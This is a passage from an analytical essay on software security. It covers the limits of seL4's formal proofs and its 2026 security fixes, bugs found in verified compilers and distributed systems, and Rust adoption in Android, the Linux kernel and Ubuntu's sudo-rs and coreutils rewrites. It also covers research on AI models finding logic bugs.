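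The original proof of functional correctness covered 8,500 lines of C and was 200,000 lines long, about 24 for each line of code. It took 11 person-years, not counting work on reusable tools. The collection of proofs has since grown to well over a million lines. Heiser argues that verifying the kernel was no more expensive than building high-assurance software in the traditional way, which guarantees nothing, but concedes that only something as reusable as a kernel could justify the effort. That was the case before models began to write proofs, a change that Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes.

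At the same rate, ten million lines would take about 13,000 person-years. The real figure would be far higher, because the effort grows with the square of the size of the specification, so a proof by this method was never an option for a kernel like Linux. Dividing a system into modules reduces the effort. If a specification of size n takes n² units of effort to verify, then k separate modules of size n/k take k(n/k)² = n²/k. The actual saving is usually smaller, because the modules' specifications usually add up to more than the original, and a kernel as small as seL4 can hardly be divided because its functions depend on each other so closely.

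According to the churn claim, changes made after release erode a rebuilt system's lead. But in the proved parts of seL4, a change that breaks a proved property also breaks the proof, and the developers can't repair the proof without repairing the code. They therefore have to deliver new features with new proofs. Until 2026, for example, the confidentiality proof held only if the system's designer permanently fixed the time allotted to each group of programs when building the kernel. Proofcraft wrote a more flexible scheduler and proved it correct, and both are in version 15.0.0. But the version that limits processor time was in use for years before its proof was ready. During those years it was carefully written but unproved C code, and the proof work eventually turned up mistakes in it.

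### What the proofs take for granted

Heiser lists several assumptions behind the proof, including that the small amount of assembly code and the boot code are correct, and that the developers have understood how the hardware works. The kernel needs assembly code, which instructs the processor directly, for jobs that C can't express. Boot code runs once, when the machine starts, and sets up the state the proof starts from. A mistake in the boot code could leave the kernel running correctly from a bad starting state.

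seL4's list of caveats adds cache and TLB management. A cache is a small, fast copy of recently used memory, and the TLB is a similar store for the table that tells the processor where each program's memory is. The kernel has to clear or update them at the right moments, or a program may see stale data. The mathematical model behind the proof leaves these mechanisms out and takes it for granted that the kernel handles them properly.

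The proof also assumes that the hardware works as its manual describes, which no proof about software can guarantee. Heiser writes that "all bets are off" if a processor has a design fault, or if an attacker can make it misbehave by using radiation, running it too fast, or exploiting Rowhammer, an effect in which very frequent access to one row of a memory chip changes bits in adjacent rows.

The confidentiality proof also can't rule out timing channels, which are still being researched, because the formal descriptions of processors deliberately leave out time. Through a timing channel, one program can sometimes learn another's secrets by measuring how long operations take. For example, a shared cache responds faster to data that the other program used recently.

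The proofs cover seL4 only when it runs on a single processor core, while a phone has several cores and a server may have dozens. The usual way of running the kernel across several cores currently relies on tests instead of a proof. Proofcraft is working on a proof for a simple arrangement in which each core runs its own copy of seL4.

Heiser says that with verification, users need only trust mathematics, apart from the proof assumptions and the hardware. These two exceptions matter in practice, because every security flaw the developers have reported in recent releases either falls under them or affects a version of the kernel that has no proof.

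### Attacks before strong AI search

DARPA, the US defence research agency, organised the best-known attacks on systems built with seL4. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme rebuilt the software of drones and other vehicles, then had professional hackers attack them. *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (Kevin Hartnett, Quanta Magazine, 2016) describes one of these exercises, in which the target was Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter made by Boeing. The hackers had six weeks and more access than a real attacker could expect, including control of one part of the onboard computer from the start. They could not break out of that part or disrupt the flight.

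This was a demanding test of isolation because the attackers didn't first have to find a way in. It resembled an attack in which someone has taken over one program on an seL4 system through an unknown flaw. The test covered the whole rebuilt aircraft, so the result can't be credited to the kernel alone.

In 2021 DARPA took a drone to DEF CON, a large hacker convention, and invited people to steal it. Heiser reports that nobody compromised the seL4-based system. This is much weaker evidence than six weeks of work by a professional team, because the convention lasts four days and Heiser does not mention how many people tried or what access they had. Many of the visitors were very skilled, but few would use a rare zero-day in a public contest.

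Both tests came before AI models could search code well. A team with six weeks has to choose a few promising ideas and leave the rest, whereas Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic could start a thousand separate searches of OpenBSD. Two flaws that seL4's developers fixed in 2026 were in every earlier version for 32-bit Arm processors, so they were in the kernel's code at the time of both tests. Nobody reported them then, though the drones may not have run an affected configuration. The clean record was thus partly the result of incomplete searching, as the honeymoon claim would predict.

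### The security fixes of 2026

Version 16.0.0, released on July 22, 2026, fixed three security flaws. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) explains which configurations each flaw affected. Two of the flaws affected configurations with a proof.

The more serious of the two flaws let a program with sufficient rights crash the entire system by asking the kernel to do cache maintenance on memory that was no longer in use at the given address. The kernel didn't check for this, so the processor raised a fault inside the kernel. The proof assumes that cache operations work, so it did not catch the missing check. The flaw affected 32-bit Arm processors when the kernel ran without hardware support for virtual machines. The Foundation rated it critical, although the two standard toolkits for building seL4 systems don't give programs the rights needed to trigger it.

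Four months earlier, Heiser had written that verification means there can be "no kernel exceptions, crashes or other undefined behavior". This was false when published for the proved configurations on 32-bit Arm. The sentence can be defended if it is read with the proof's assumptions, which Heiser lists on the page before, but that list doesn't mention caches by name, and a reader choosing a kernel for a safety-critical machine would take the sentence as a promise. It would be more exact to say that the kernel cannot crash unless one of its proof assumptions is wrong.

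The other flaw concerned a register, a small storage location inside the processor. When the kernel switches from one program to another, it must save the registers and restore them later. On Arm processors with support for virtual machines, the kernel failed to do this for one register that guest operating systems use. With the right timing, one guest could change a value that another was about to read. The damage was limited to that register, and the Foundation rated the flaw medium severity.

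This flaw was small, but it better illustrates what an assumption can hide. Integrity means no write without authority. Proofcraft completed the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm in April 2025, yet the kernel still allowed such a write for the next fifteen months. The theorem was true throughout, but it assumed that switching between programs works correctly, which wasn't quite true of the machine the real kernel was running on.

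The third flaw was the most dangerous. A virtual machine and the virtual machine monitor that runs it, if both were malicious, could make the kernel execute the attacker's code and so take complete control of the computer. The flaw affected only 64-bit x86 processors with virtual machine support turned on, a configuration without a proof. It had been there since version 13.0.0, released in July 2024. On seL4 each virtual machine has its own monitor, and Heiser explains that users need not trust a monitor because it cannot break the isolation between virtual machines, but in this configuration it could. Someone who chose seL4 for its proof and then ran virtual machines on an ordinary Intel server would have been exposed to this flaw, because the proof did not cover that setup.

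Earlier releases show the same pattern. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024), all the security fixes in that version were for configurations or parts of the kernel without a proof. One fixed a crash during cache maintenance on 64-bit Arm, so it is more surprising that a similar crash on 32-bit Arm survived for two more years. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) credits Mathieu Mirmont, of the cloud company Neutrality, with finding and fixing a crash in the x86 code for virtual machines. The bug had been there since version 4.0.0.

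| Fixed in | Effect of the flaw | Did it affect proved configurations? | Where it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0.0 (July 2024) | Crash | No | Virtual machines on several Arm cores |
| 13.0.0 (July 2024) | Crash | No | Cache maintenance on 64-bit Arm |
| 14.0.0 (November 2025) | Crash | No | Virtual machines on x86 |
| 16.0.0 (July 2026) | Crash | Yes | Cache maintenance on 32-bit Arm |
| 16.0.0 (July 2026) | One guest changes another's register | Yes | Switching between programs on Arm |
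| 16.0.0 (July 2026) | Complete control | No | Virtual machines on 64-bit x86 |

None of the six flaws is a case of the C code departing from the specification within the limits of the proof. Such a case would refute the class-removal claim for seL4, because either the proof or the program that checked it would have to be wrong. The flaws also got less severe as the proofs covered more. The only flaw that gave an attacker control was in an unproved configuration, while those in proved configurations caused a crash and a minor leak. Six flaws are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern is what one would expect if the proofs work and the remaining mistakes lie just outside what they cover.

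The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* explains why a verified kernel still needs tests. Its first example is code that the proof assumes is correct, such as cache handling. The developers knew this code was a weak point and tested it fairly densely, but a crash bug remained in it through every version up to 2026.

### Whether AI has searched seL4

The Foundation credits no AI tool for the fixes in version 16.0.0. It says people found a number of the problems, not all of them security flaws, while working on the proofs for the kernel variant that limits processor time. Verification has long helped find bugs this way, because someone trying to prove code correct has to understand every case and gets stuck at the ones that are wrong.

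Version 17.0.0 followed later in 2026. For this release the developers audited configurations without a proof, along with the code in proved configurations that the proofs don't cover. The seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting "a number of these issues" and writes that the audit strengthened every part of the kernel that the proofs don't cover. It doesn't say how Anthropic found the issues, but Anthropic routinely searches open-source software with its Claude models, so a model probably found at least some of them.

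If so, this is the first known result of AI-assisted search on a kernel with a proof, and it fits the earlier pattern, because all the reported problems were outside the proofs. But as of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an account of such a search that gives the model, the number of runs and the cost, so we can't compare seL4 with OpenBSD on equal terms. We also don't know how much of Anthropic's effort went into searching the proved code. A thousand runs there without a finding would be impressive, but a model that had read the proofs' documentation might sensibly have skipped that code.

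The list of assumptions is public, which helps both attackers and defenders. A flaw in a legacy kernel may be anywhere in millions of lines, but attackers of seL4 can look up which parts have no proof and search only those. The developers can do the same, and a few thousand lines of unproved code are much easier to search than all of Linux. They may be able to check this code thoroughly with several tools after every change, as curl's maintainers try to do with a much larger program.

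### Where other verified programs failed

A verified compiler gives a better idea of how a proof stands up to heavy automated search. CompCert translates C into machine code, and most of it comes with a proof that it never changes a program's meaning. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it alongside ordinary compilers such as GCC and LLVM in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They used a tool called Csmith to generate random C programs, compared the different compilers' results, and found more than 325 previously unknown bugs.

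CompCert had bugs too. Six were in its front end, which reads C code and prepares it for translation, and which had no proof at the time. Two more arose because the proof relied on an incomplete description of the processor, one that omitted the limit on how large a number fits into a certain instruction. The program that handles the next step caught those two errors. The team found no bugs in the middle part of CompCert, which rearranges code to make it faster and had a proof, though they found bugs in that part of every other compiler. The seL4 Foundation's page on its proofs reproduces the team's statement that they spent about six CPU-years testing a version of CompCert then in development without finding any wrong code.

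Csmith tested the old compilers and the new one about equally. It found bugs in every conventional compiler but none in CompCert's proved code. That advantage came from CompCert's design rather than its unfamiliarity, since Csmith's random programs don't depend on anybody knowing how a compiler works inside. After Csmith found bugs in CompCert's front end, CompCert's author extended the proof to cover more of that code. But a random generator is a much cruder way to find bugs than a current AI model, and wrong translations are only one kind of mistake.

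Verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network, did less well. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three of them, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong answers to users. Eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in the specifications, so the code had been proved to match an incorrect description of what it should do. Two were in the tools that check the proofs. The team found no mistakes in the systems' protocols, the rules by which the computers agree with each other, which are notoriously hard to get right.

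The bugs in specifications and tools are more worrying than the others because they are in parts that a user would consider proved. The seL4 project has reported nothing comparable in recent releases, perhaps because far more people have worked with its proofs, and for much longer, than with those of the three research prototypes. Fonseca and colleagues also built a testing tool that focused on the boundaries between proved and unproved code and could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Anyone who directs an AI model at the same boundaries can expect similar results.

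Cryptographic code has often been chosen for verification because it is short and mistakes in it have serious consequences. In November 2025 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux, a library with proofs for several new encryption and signature methods, computed wrong results on some Arm processors. The error was in a small routine that stands in for a special instruction when the processor lacks it. The proofs assumed that this routine behaved correctly. The mistake is almost the same as the one with the register in seL4, where the mathematics was sound but relied on a wrong description of the machine.

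In all these cases, most of the flaws were where proved code met something else, and hardly any were in the proved code. So a proof largely protects the code it covers, but attackers will keep finding flaws in the code around it, as they do in a legacy system. AI-assisted search will go through that surrounding code just as fast. The whole system's security therefore depends on how small the surrounding code is and whether its owners keep searching it for flaws.

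### What has to run on top of the kernel

seL4 has no file system, no networking and not a single device driver. Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes" and admits that building a good system on it takes rare expertise. Most successful projects were close collaborations with its creators, or came from companies that hired several graduates of UNSW. Some of those projects are large. The Chinese carmaker NIO has put seL4 in mass-produced electric cars since 2024, and according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has worked with the kernel for ten years.

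Everything above the kernel needs its own protection. LionsOS, an open-source operating system from Heiser's group, divides operating system services into small modules and runs each as a separate program that seL4 isolates from the others. A designer chooses the modules for one particular device and fixes in advance which of them may communicate. Most modules have fewer than 500 lines of code. A second-year student wrote the driver for one common network chip in 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same chip has 4,775. By the rule of one to three bugs per thousand lines, the LionsOS driver would have at most two bugs and the Linux driver up to fourteen, although the simpler driver may also do less.

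Small modules also make proof feasible, because the effort of verification grows steeply with size. Early trials suggest that automatic tools can verify such components one at a time, because seL4 ensures that they can affect each other only through agreed channels. *Verifying the seL4 Microkit*, by Weibel, Kocsis and colleagues, applies this approach to the Microkit, a thin layer between seL4 and LionsOS. The tools proved that the Microkit's code is correct without hand-written proofs. The researchers also verified the translation from the designer's plan of the system into the capabilities that the kernel enforces. This matters because even a correct kernel will enforce the wrong permissions if they are set up incorrectly.

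Nobody can rewrite every driver, so LionsOS can also run an unmodified Linux driver inside its own virtual machine. The driver keeps all its flaws, along with those of the Linux kernel around it. seL4 and a hardware unit that limits which memory a device can reach should confine an attacker who exploits them. Heiser advises against running drivers this way for safety-critical devices, since whatever depends on the driver still depends on Linux. The DornerWorks engineers adapting a satellite platform built on seL4 plan to phase out legacy code by putting all the old flight software in a virtual machine, then moving its functions one by one into protected programs.

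The shop payment terminal that Heiser's article uses as a sample design shows how much old code a new system may still contain. Its developers wrote most of the modules from scratch, but they took the graphics driver from Linux and the network stack and network file client from other projects. An AI model searching the terminal for flaws would do best to start with this borrowed code. If it found a flaw in the network stack, an attacker could cut off the terminal's connection or read unencrypted traffic, but couldn't reach the payment program's memory.

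A flaw in the payment program itself would be worse. That program has legitimate access to the customers' data, so an attacker who took it over could misuse the data without breaking any rule the kernel enforces. Anjana Rajan, a former US cybersecurity official, made the general point that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability" in the abstract of a keynote for the 2026 seL4 summit. Designers can reduce the problem by giving each program as little access as possible, but some program has to handle the valuable data. LionsOS is also still young. The firewall that its developers, the Trustworthy Systems group at UNSW, presented in November 2025 was built from isolated modules and could do only a small part of what a commercial firewall does.

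## Android and the Unix tools: replacing C and C++ with Rust

seL4's developers needed 11 person-years to prove a very small kernel correct. Rust's compiler checks much less, since it only tries to establish that a program is memory-safe, but it does so automatically for programs of any size. Google's Android had about 5 million lines of Rust by late 2025. Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux from the company Canonical, now uses Rust versions of many of its basic commands.

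Google and Ubuntu got very different results from adopting Rust. Google mostly wrote new components in Rust and left its old C and C++ in place, whereas Ubuntu replaced mature C programs with Rust rewrites.

### How Rust prevents memory errors

Every value in a Rust program has one owner, usually a variable. When the owner goes out of scope, the program frees the value's memory, so programmers don't free memory by hand and can't free it twice. Other parts of the program can borrow the value through references, under two main rules. No reference may outlast the value it points to, and a reference that can change the value must be the only one in use. The compiler rejects a program that breaks these rules.

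Suppose a program holds a reference to the first item in a list and then adds another item. If the list has outgrown its block of memory, the program moves it to a larger block and frees the old one, which leaves the reference pointing to freed memory. An attacker who can put data there may be able to take over the program. A C++ compiler accepts this code, but Rust's compiler rejects it because adding an item changes the list while a reference to one of its items is still in use.

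The compiler usually can't determine in advance which position in a list a program will access, so it adds a check that runs each time. If the program tries to read the twelfth item in a list of ten, it panics, meaning it stops instead of reading whatever comes next in memory. An attacker who can cause a panic can crash the program but doesn't gain control of it.

*No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes universal properties, which every program should have, from arbitrary ones that belong to a single program, such as a rule that each voter votes only once. Memory safety is universal, so a language can enforce it for every program, which it can't do for the voting rule. But Rust doesn't guarantee every universal property. *Kani* (Zech, 2026), which presents a tool for checking such properties, notes that Rust's ownership rules don't guarantee that a program never panics or that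 its unsafe code is sound.

Programmers need unsafe code for jobs the compiler can't check, such as controlling hardware or calling a library written in C. Inside a block marked unsafe, they may use raw memory addresses, but they are responsible for using them correctly. Most of Rust's other checks still apply there. But a mistake in an unsafe block can corrupt memory anywhere in the program, even in parts with only safe code. An unsafe block is much like a proof assumption in seL4, because the other guarantees depend on it and reviewers know where to find it.

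Every Rust program also relies on the language's standard library, which contains a lot of unsafe code. Microsoft's FORGE Lab searched the library with an AI system called Hyenas and found several memory flaws, some of which a program written entirely in safe Rust could trigger. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) traces them to unsafe code that wrongly relied on other code not to panic halfway through an operation, on functions supplied by the library's users to be correct, or on the underlying system.

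The Rust compiler has flaws too. Anthropic asked its Claude model to prove that safe Rust is really safe, and the model produced dozens of counterexamples. One, a five-line program with no unsafe code, reads memory after freeing it. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the compiler had accepted such programs since April 2019 and that about 178 similar issues were open in early December 2026. In October, someone reported an 11-year-old flaw of the same type. The Rust project said that exploiting it would take deliberately malicious code (Owen, 2026, *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means*).

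An attacker who sends a hostile image to a Rust program can't use one of these compiler flaws unless the program already contains the unusual code that triggers it. The flaws are more useful to someone who can contribute code, for instance to a small library that many programs include, because reviewers may approve code without checking it closely if it has no unsafe blocks.

### Android: new code in Rust, old code left to age

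Memory flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that their share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

Google achieved this without rewriting Android. Its developers wrote a growing share of the new code in Rust, and by 2025 they were adding slightly more Rust than C++. Meanwhile, people kept finding and fixing flaws in the old code. If the number of other flaws stayed about the same, the number of memory flaws fell at a yearly rate of at least 0.42. That is close to the rate of 0.4 at which old flaws disappear in Google's simulation. The agreement is only rough, because the number of other flaws surely changed too, and developers were still adding C++.

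Google's best-known figure is that Android's Rust code has over 1,000 times fewer memory flaws per line than its C and C++. Vander Stoep, who works on Android security at Google, compared the one potential memory vulnerability found in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, with Google's historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. The ratio is about 5,000, which Vander Stoep rounds down to "more than 1000x".

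A rate based on a single flaw is uncertain, but chance alone can't explain the result. With one flaw observed, the expected number could plausibly be as high as five or six, and Rust's flaw rate would still be nearly 900 times lower than that of C and C++.

The age of the code is a more serious problem. Most of Android's Rust dates from 2023 or later, and flaws in large open-source projects used to survive for about four years on average. If the Rust code was two years old on average and people found its flaws at that rate, they had found about 39% of them. Correcting for this would raise the estimate two- or threefold. Attackers may also have studied the Rust code less than the old C. But at the density Google gives for C, 5 million lines would have about 5,000 memory flaws, and lack of attention is unlikely to have hidden all but one of them.

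The weakest part of the calculation is the figure for C and C++, because Vander Stoep doesn't explain how Google counted. Ozment and Schechter's study of OpenBSD found fewer than seven reported flaws of all types per million lines over seven and a half years, less than a hundredth of Google's figure for memory flaws alone. If the comparable density for Android's C were 10 per million, Rust's advantage would be fiftyfold. The Rust and C++ components also differ. Android's old C and C++ includes much of the code that decodes video and handles radio signals, where hostile input arrives constantly and mistakes are easy to make. A fairer test would compare Rust and C++ code that does similar work and was new in the same years, but Google has not published one.

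About 4% of Android's Rust, or some 200,000 lines, is unsafe code. If those lines had as many memory flaws per line as Google's historical C, they would contain about 200. Vander Stoep suggests several reasons why they contain fewer, including that some of Rust's checks still apply in unsafe blocks and that reviewers pay those blocks extra attention. This evidence also depends on how thoroughly people have searched for flaws.

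Rust seems to reduce some ordinary mistakes as well. Google's developers undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. The Rust changes also needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent 25% less time in review. Many of the same engineers write both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, although they may have chosen Rust for projects that were easier to get right. A low rollback rate mostly shows that changes didn't break anything noticeable, and a missing permission check may go unnoticed for years.

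### The near miss in CrabbyAVIF

The only vulnerability Google included in its calculation was CVE-2025-48530, in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust library that decodes AVIF images. An error in unsafe code let the library write past the end of a block of memory. Google found and fixed the vulnerability before any public release, and assigned it a CVE number mainly to make sure the fix got priority.

Even in a released version, the flaw would not have been exploitable on most phones. Android's default memory allocator, Scudo, surrounds large blocks with guard pages, regions of memory that no program may access. The faulty write hit a guard page and crashed the program. The crash helped Google find the flaw, but the crash reports didn't show that an overflow was the cause, which slowed the response.

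Engineers developed guard pages to protect C programs long before Rust existed. Google still relies on them to protect the Rust code that the compiler can't check. Some manufacturers ship phones with an allocator other than Scudo, on which the same flaw could have been dangerous. Google is trying to make Scudo mandatory.

### Android under AI search

As of early December 2026, Google did not seem to have published memory flaws' share of the year's total, which would be the first such figure from a period of strong AI search for flaws. Android's monthly bulletin listed 216 flaws of all kinds in November, 23 of them critical, up from 25 flaws in October, according to the Japanese software site 窓の杜 in *2026年11月のAndroidセキュリティ情報、216件の脆弱性* (2026). Arghire (2026) reports in *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* that the most severe was in Android's Framework layer and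 let an attacker run code remotely without any action by the phone's owner. Much of that layer is written in Java and Kotlin, which are memory-safe like Rust, so this may not have been a memory flaw.

In December Google fixed another 85 flaws in Android 17. At least two could also let an attacker run code without the owner doing anything, according to The Hacker News' *Google Fixes Android Video Decoder and IMS Flaws That Could Allow RCE* (2026). RodHat's *Android 17 QPR2* (2026) describes one as a write outside memory bounds in the decoder for the old MPEG-2 video format. The other was a race (an error that depends on the timing of two operations) that corrupted memory in the software that carriers use for calls. Safe Rust prevents both types of error, so the faulty code was presumably C, C++ or unsafe Rust. Google knew of no attacks using any of the 85 flaws.

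Memory flaws may well make up a larger share of Android's total in 2026 than in 2025, even if Google's strategy is working, because AI speeds up the discovery of the remaining flaws in old C and C++ code, and many of those are memory errors. A temporary rise would therefore be weak evidence against Rust. The language and age of the code behind each memory flaw would be a better test. If AI search starts finding many memory flaws in Rust code from the last few years, Google's density figure will turn out to be a product of the honeymoon period. AI search has already found some in Rust code outside Android, in the standard library and in a virtual machine monitor.

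### Rust in the Linux kernel

Linux has accepted Rust code since 2022, but nearly all of the kernel is still C. Version 6.12 was the first Android kernel to support Rust and the first to include a Rust driver in finished products. Vander Stoep reports that Google is working with the chip designer Arm and the software company Collabora on a Rust driver for graphics processors. Drivers are an obvious place to start because they are often new code and a mistake in one can give an attacker control of the whole machine.

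In December 2025, the kernel's maintainers issued CVE-2025-68260, the first CVE for Rust code in the main version of Linux. The flaw was in a Rust rewrite of Binder, the driver that Android programs use to communicate with each other. An unsafe block relied on no other part of the driver changing a list at the same time, but another part could, which corrupted memory and caused a crash. The mistake resembles the ones in the standard library, where unsafe code also relied on a condition that didn't always hold.

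The kernel has had too little Rust for too short a time to support an estimate of flaws per line. A kernel driver also needs more unsafe code than most programs, because it works directly with hardware and the C code around it. Google's results for Android as a whole may therefore be too optimistic as a guide to kernels.

### Rewriting sudo

Ubuntu 25.10, released in October 2025, made two Rust rewrites the default. One, sudo-rs, replaces sudo, the program that lets a user run a command with an administrator's powers. The other, uutils, replaces the GNU core utilities, about a hundred basic commands for tasks such as copying and deleting files.

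The first problem was a bug unrelated to memory. When a script requested the time a file had last changed, the new version of the `date` command returned the current time instead. It's FOSS's *Ubuntu's Rust Transition Hits Another Bump as sudo-rs Security Vulnerabilities Show Up* reports that this stopped Ubuntu 25.10 machines from automatically checking for updates. Delayed updates are themselves a security problem, so this small difference in behaviour undid some of the benefit of a safer language until Ubuntu fixed it.

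In November 2025, the sudo-rs project fixed two vulnerabilities, both logic bugs. The first, which Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-64170* (2025) rates low in severity, displayed a partly typed password on the screen if the user waited too long to finish it. The second, which Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-64517* (2025) rates medium, affected systems where users authenticate with the password of the account they want to use. sudo-rs recorded the wrong user as having authenticated, so a later command could skip a required password check.

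The original sudo had more serious flaws a few months earlier. Ubuntu's *USN-7604-1* (2025) describes two that Rich Mirch found, both also logic bugs. One let a user get around rules that apply only on certain machines, and the other could let a user run any command as root, the account with full control. A memory-safe language would not have prevented either, but it would have prevented a memory error that the security firm Qualys found in 2021, which had been in sudo for nearly ten years and gave any local user root.

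Two flaws on each side are too few to rank the programs, but the affected versions help date some of them. The sudo-rs flaws first appeared in versions 0.2.5 and 0.2.7, so they came from later changes, not the original rewrite. In the old sudo, the flaw that gave root access affected only Ubuntu 24.04 and later, so it was probably recent too. Both programs therefore fit the churn claim, at least for logic bugs.

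### The audit of the core utilities

uutils has had much closer scrutiny. Canonical's own review raised serious concerns, so the company hired the security firm Zellic to examine the tools before Ubuntu 26.04, a release that it supports for years. Zellic looked at the most security-sensitive tools in December 2025 and January 2026, and the rest in February and March. Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* gives a total of 113 issues, 73 from the first round and 40 from the second. Of the first 73, Zellic rated 7 critical, 11 high, 29 medium and 26 low, as Coopersmith (2026) reports in *Security audit of rust-coreutils*.

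In April 2026 Canonical published CVE entries for 44 flaws in uutils, most of them from the audit. The Rust consultancy corrode reviewed the list in *Bugs Rust Won't Catch* and found no buffer overflows, uses of freed memory or other memory errors. The GNU tools had at least nine memory errors between 2021 and 2026, including one in the `split` command in 2024 that wrote past the end of a block of memory. On this measure the rewrite did what its developers hoped. The consultancy also wrote that the Rust version had never shipped a memory error, but a critic soon pointed to an earlier public advisory that contradicts this.

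All 44 are therefore logic bugs. The largest group is races between a check and the action that depends on it. A tool checks a file by name and then acts on the same name, but in between, another user may have made that name point to a different file. If an administrator is running the tool, it may then overwrite or expose a protected file. At least eleven of the descriptions in *uutils coreutils CVEs* (Funk, 2026) involve this kind of gap between two steps.

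corrode thinks this mistake may be easier to make in Rust than in C. The convenient file functions in Rust's standard library take a name and look it up again at each call. C programmers more naturally open a file once and keep working with the open file, which nobody can swap. Rust's standard text type also accepts only valid Unicode, while Unix file names can contain any bytes except two, and several of the tools crashed or damaged data when they met other bytes. A safer language thus removed one class of flaw and made two others somewhat more likely.

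### Mistakes that the old tools no longer made

The CVE descriptions allow a rough check of Joel Spolsky's warning that a team starting over will repeat old mistakes. According to at least nine of the 44 descriptions, the GNU tool handles the same case correctly, and Funk or corrode shows the same for some of the others.

| Tool | Mistake in the Rust version | What the GNU version does |
|---|---|---|
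| `chroot` | Looks up a user only after entering a new file system, which may be under an attacker's control | Looks up the user first |
| `kill` | Reads `-1` as an instruction to stop every process the user can see | Reads `-1` as a signal number and asks which process |
| `cp` | Can leave a copy with special privileges when it fails to preserve the file's owner | Removes the privileges |
| `nohup` | Lets other users read the output file | Lets only the owner read it |
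| `comm` | Replaces bytes that aren't valid text, which corrupts the output | Copies the bytes unchanged |
| `sort` | Crashes on some unusual file names | Accepts them |

corrode considers the `chroot` flaw the worst of all, because it could let a local attacker run code as root. The descriptions don't reveal whether the GNU developers once made the same mistakes and fixed them, or avoided them from the start. For an administrator the difference hardly matters, because the old tool was safe in these cases and its replacement wasn't. The uutils developers now run the GNU project's own tests on their code, which is a version of PentesterLab's advice to turn every old vulnerability into a test.

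Funk is a GNU developer and concedes that this may lead to overestimating the bugs' real impact. Many of them matter only on a machine with several users, or when a script relies on a tool's exact behaviour. But Funk found that three of the published flaws, in `mkfifo`, `nohup` and `tail`, were still present in a fully updated Ubuntu 26.04.

Ubuntu 26.04 kept the GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm` because eight race conditions in the Rust versions were still unfixed in late April. These are among the most used Unix commands, and administrators often run them with full privileges. Canonical evidently judged the known races in the Rust versions to be a greater risk than any memory errors that might remain in the C versions. It planned to switch to Rust for all the tools in 26.10.

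The audit doesn't show whether the rewrite is safer overall than the GNU tools, because nobody seems to have examined those equally closely at the same time. Zellic also did not review how Ubuntu builds and packages the tools. A commenter on Ubuntu's announcement found that the package included the source code of 409 other Rust packages and asked whether anyone had audited them, but got no clear answer. Some of those packages may not end up in the finished programs, but the rewrite still relies on code from many more outside projects than the GNU tools do, and an attacker could add malicious code to any of them.

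### AI search for logic bugs

The uutils audit relied on skilled people, and Ubuntu's account doesn't mention AI tools. Until late 2026, most AI searches looked for memory errors, so they were of limited use for judging memory-safe code. Early that year, Anthropic explained that it had focused on memory errors because they are easy to confirm. Memory corruption usually crashes a program or sets off a standard detection tool, while a program with a logic bug keeps running. Rust code could therefore look better under AI search partly because the search skipped the flaws that Rust code was most likely to have.

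Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2, 2026) tests how well models do without such signals. The researchers collected 21 logic bugs that developers had disclosed and fixed between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in the database program SQLite, eight in image-png (a Rust library for PNG images), and four in the compression tools zstd and Brotli. Each bug broke an invariant, a rule that the program should always follow. The model received the source code from before the fix and had to produce an input that made the old and fixed versions behave differently. The researchers could confirm a find automatically by comparing the two versions, a check that isn't available in a search for unknown bugs.

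Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, reports that researchers compared four methods, running each three times per bug with a model called Claude Mythos 5. In agentic code review, the model reads the code and checks suspected bugs. In an informal correctness proof, it tries to argue step by step that the code is correct, and looks for a bug wherever the argument fails. The other two methods combined the model with older techniques, fuzzing and symbolic execution. Symbolic execution works out mathematically which inputs lead a program down each path. In "blind" trials the model had only the code, and in "informed" trials the researchers also told it which rule the bug broke.

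| Method | Bugs found blind (of 21) | Bugs found when told the rule (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution with a model | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing with a model | 0 | 1 |

The 13 findings attributed to symbolic execution came from the model's reading of the code, and the mathematical engine confirmed only two of them. The simplest methods worked best. Fuzzing, which had found many memory errors in the previous decade, was nearly useless here.

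The gap between the columns bears on Saxe's prediction that logic bugs will keep requiring people who know the intended rule. The model found almost all the bugs when told the rule and about half through code review without it, so models can often infer what a program should do from the code itself. Newer models do this better. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Part of that improvement may be memory, because newer models have seen some of these old bugs in their training data, as Antipov (2026) notes in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*. The sample is also small. Image formats and databases follow published standards that a model can learn, while the rules of Saxe's hospital may exist only inside the hospital.

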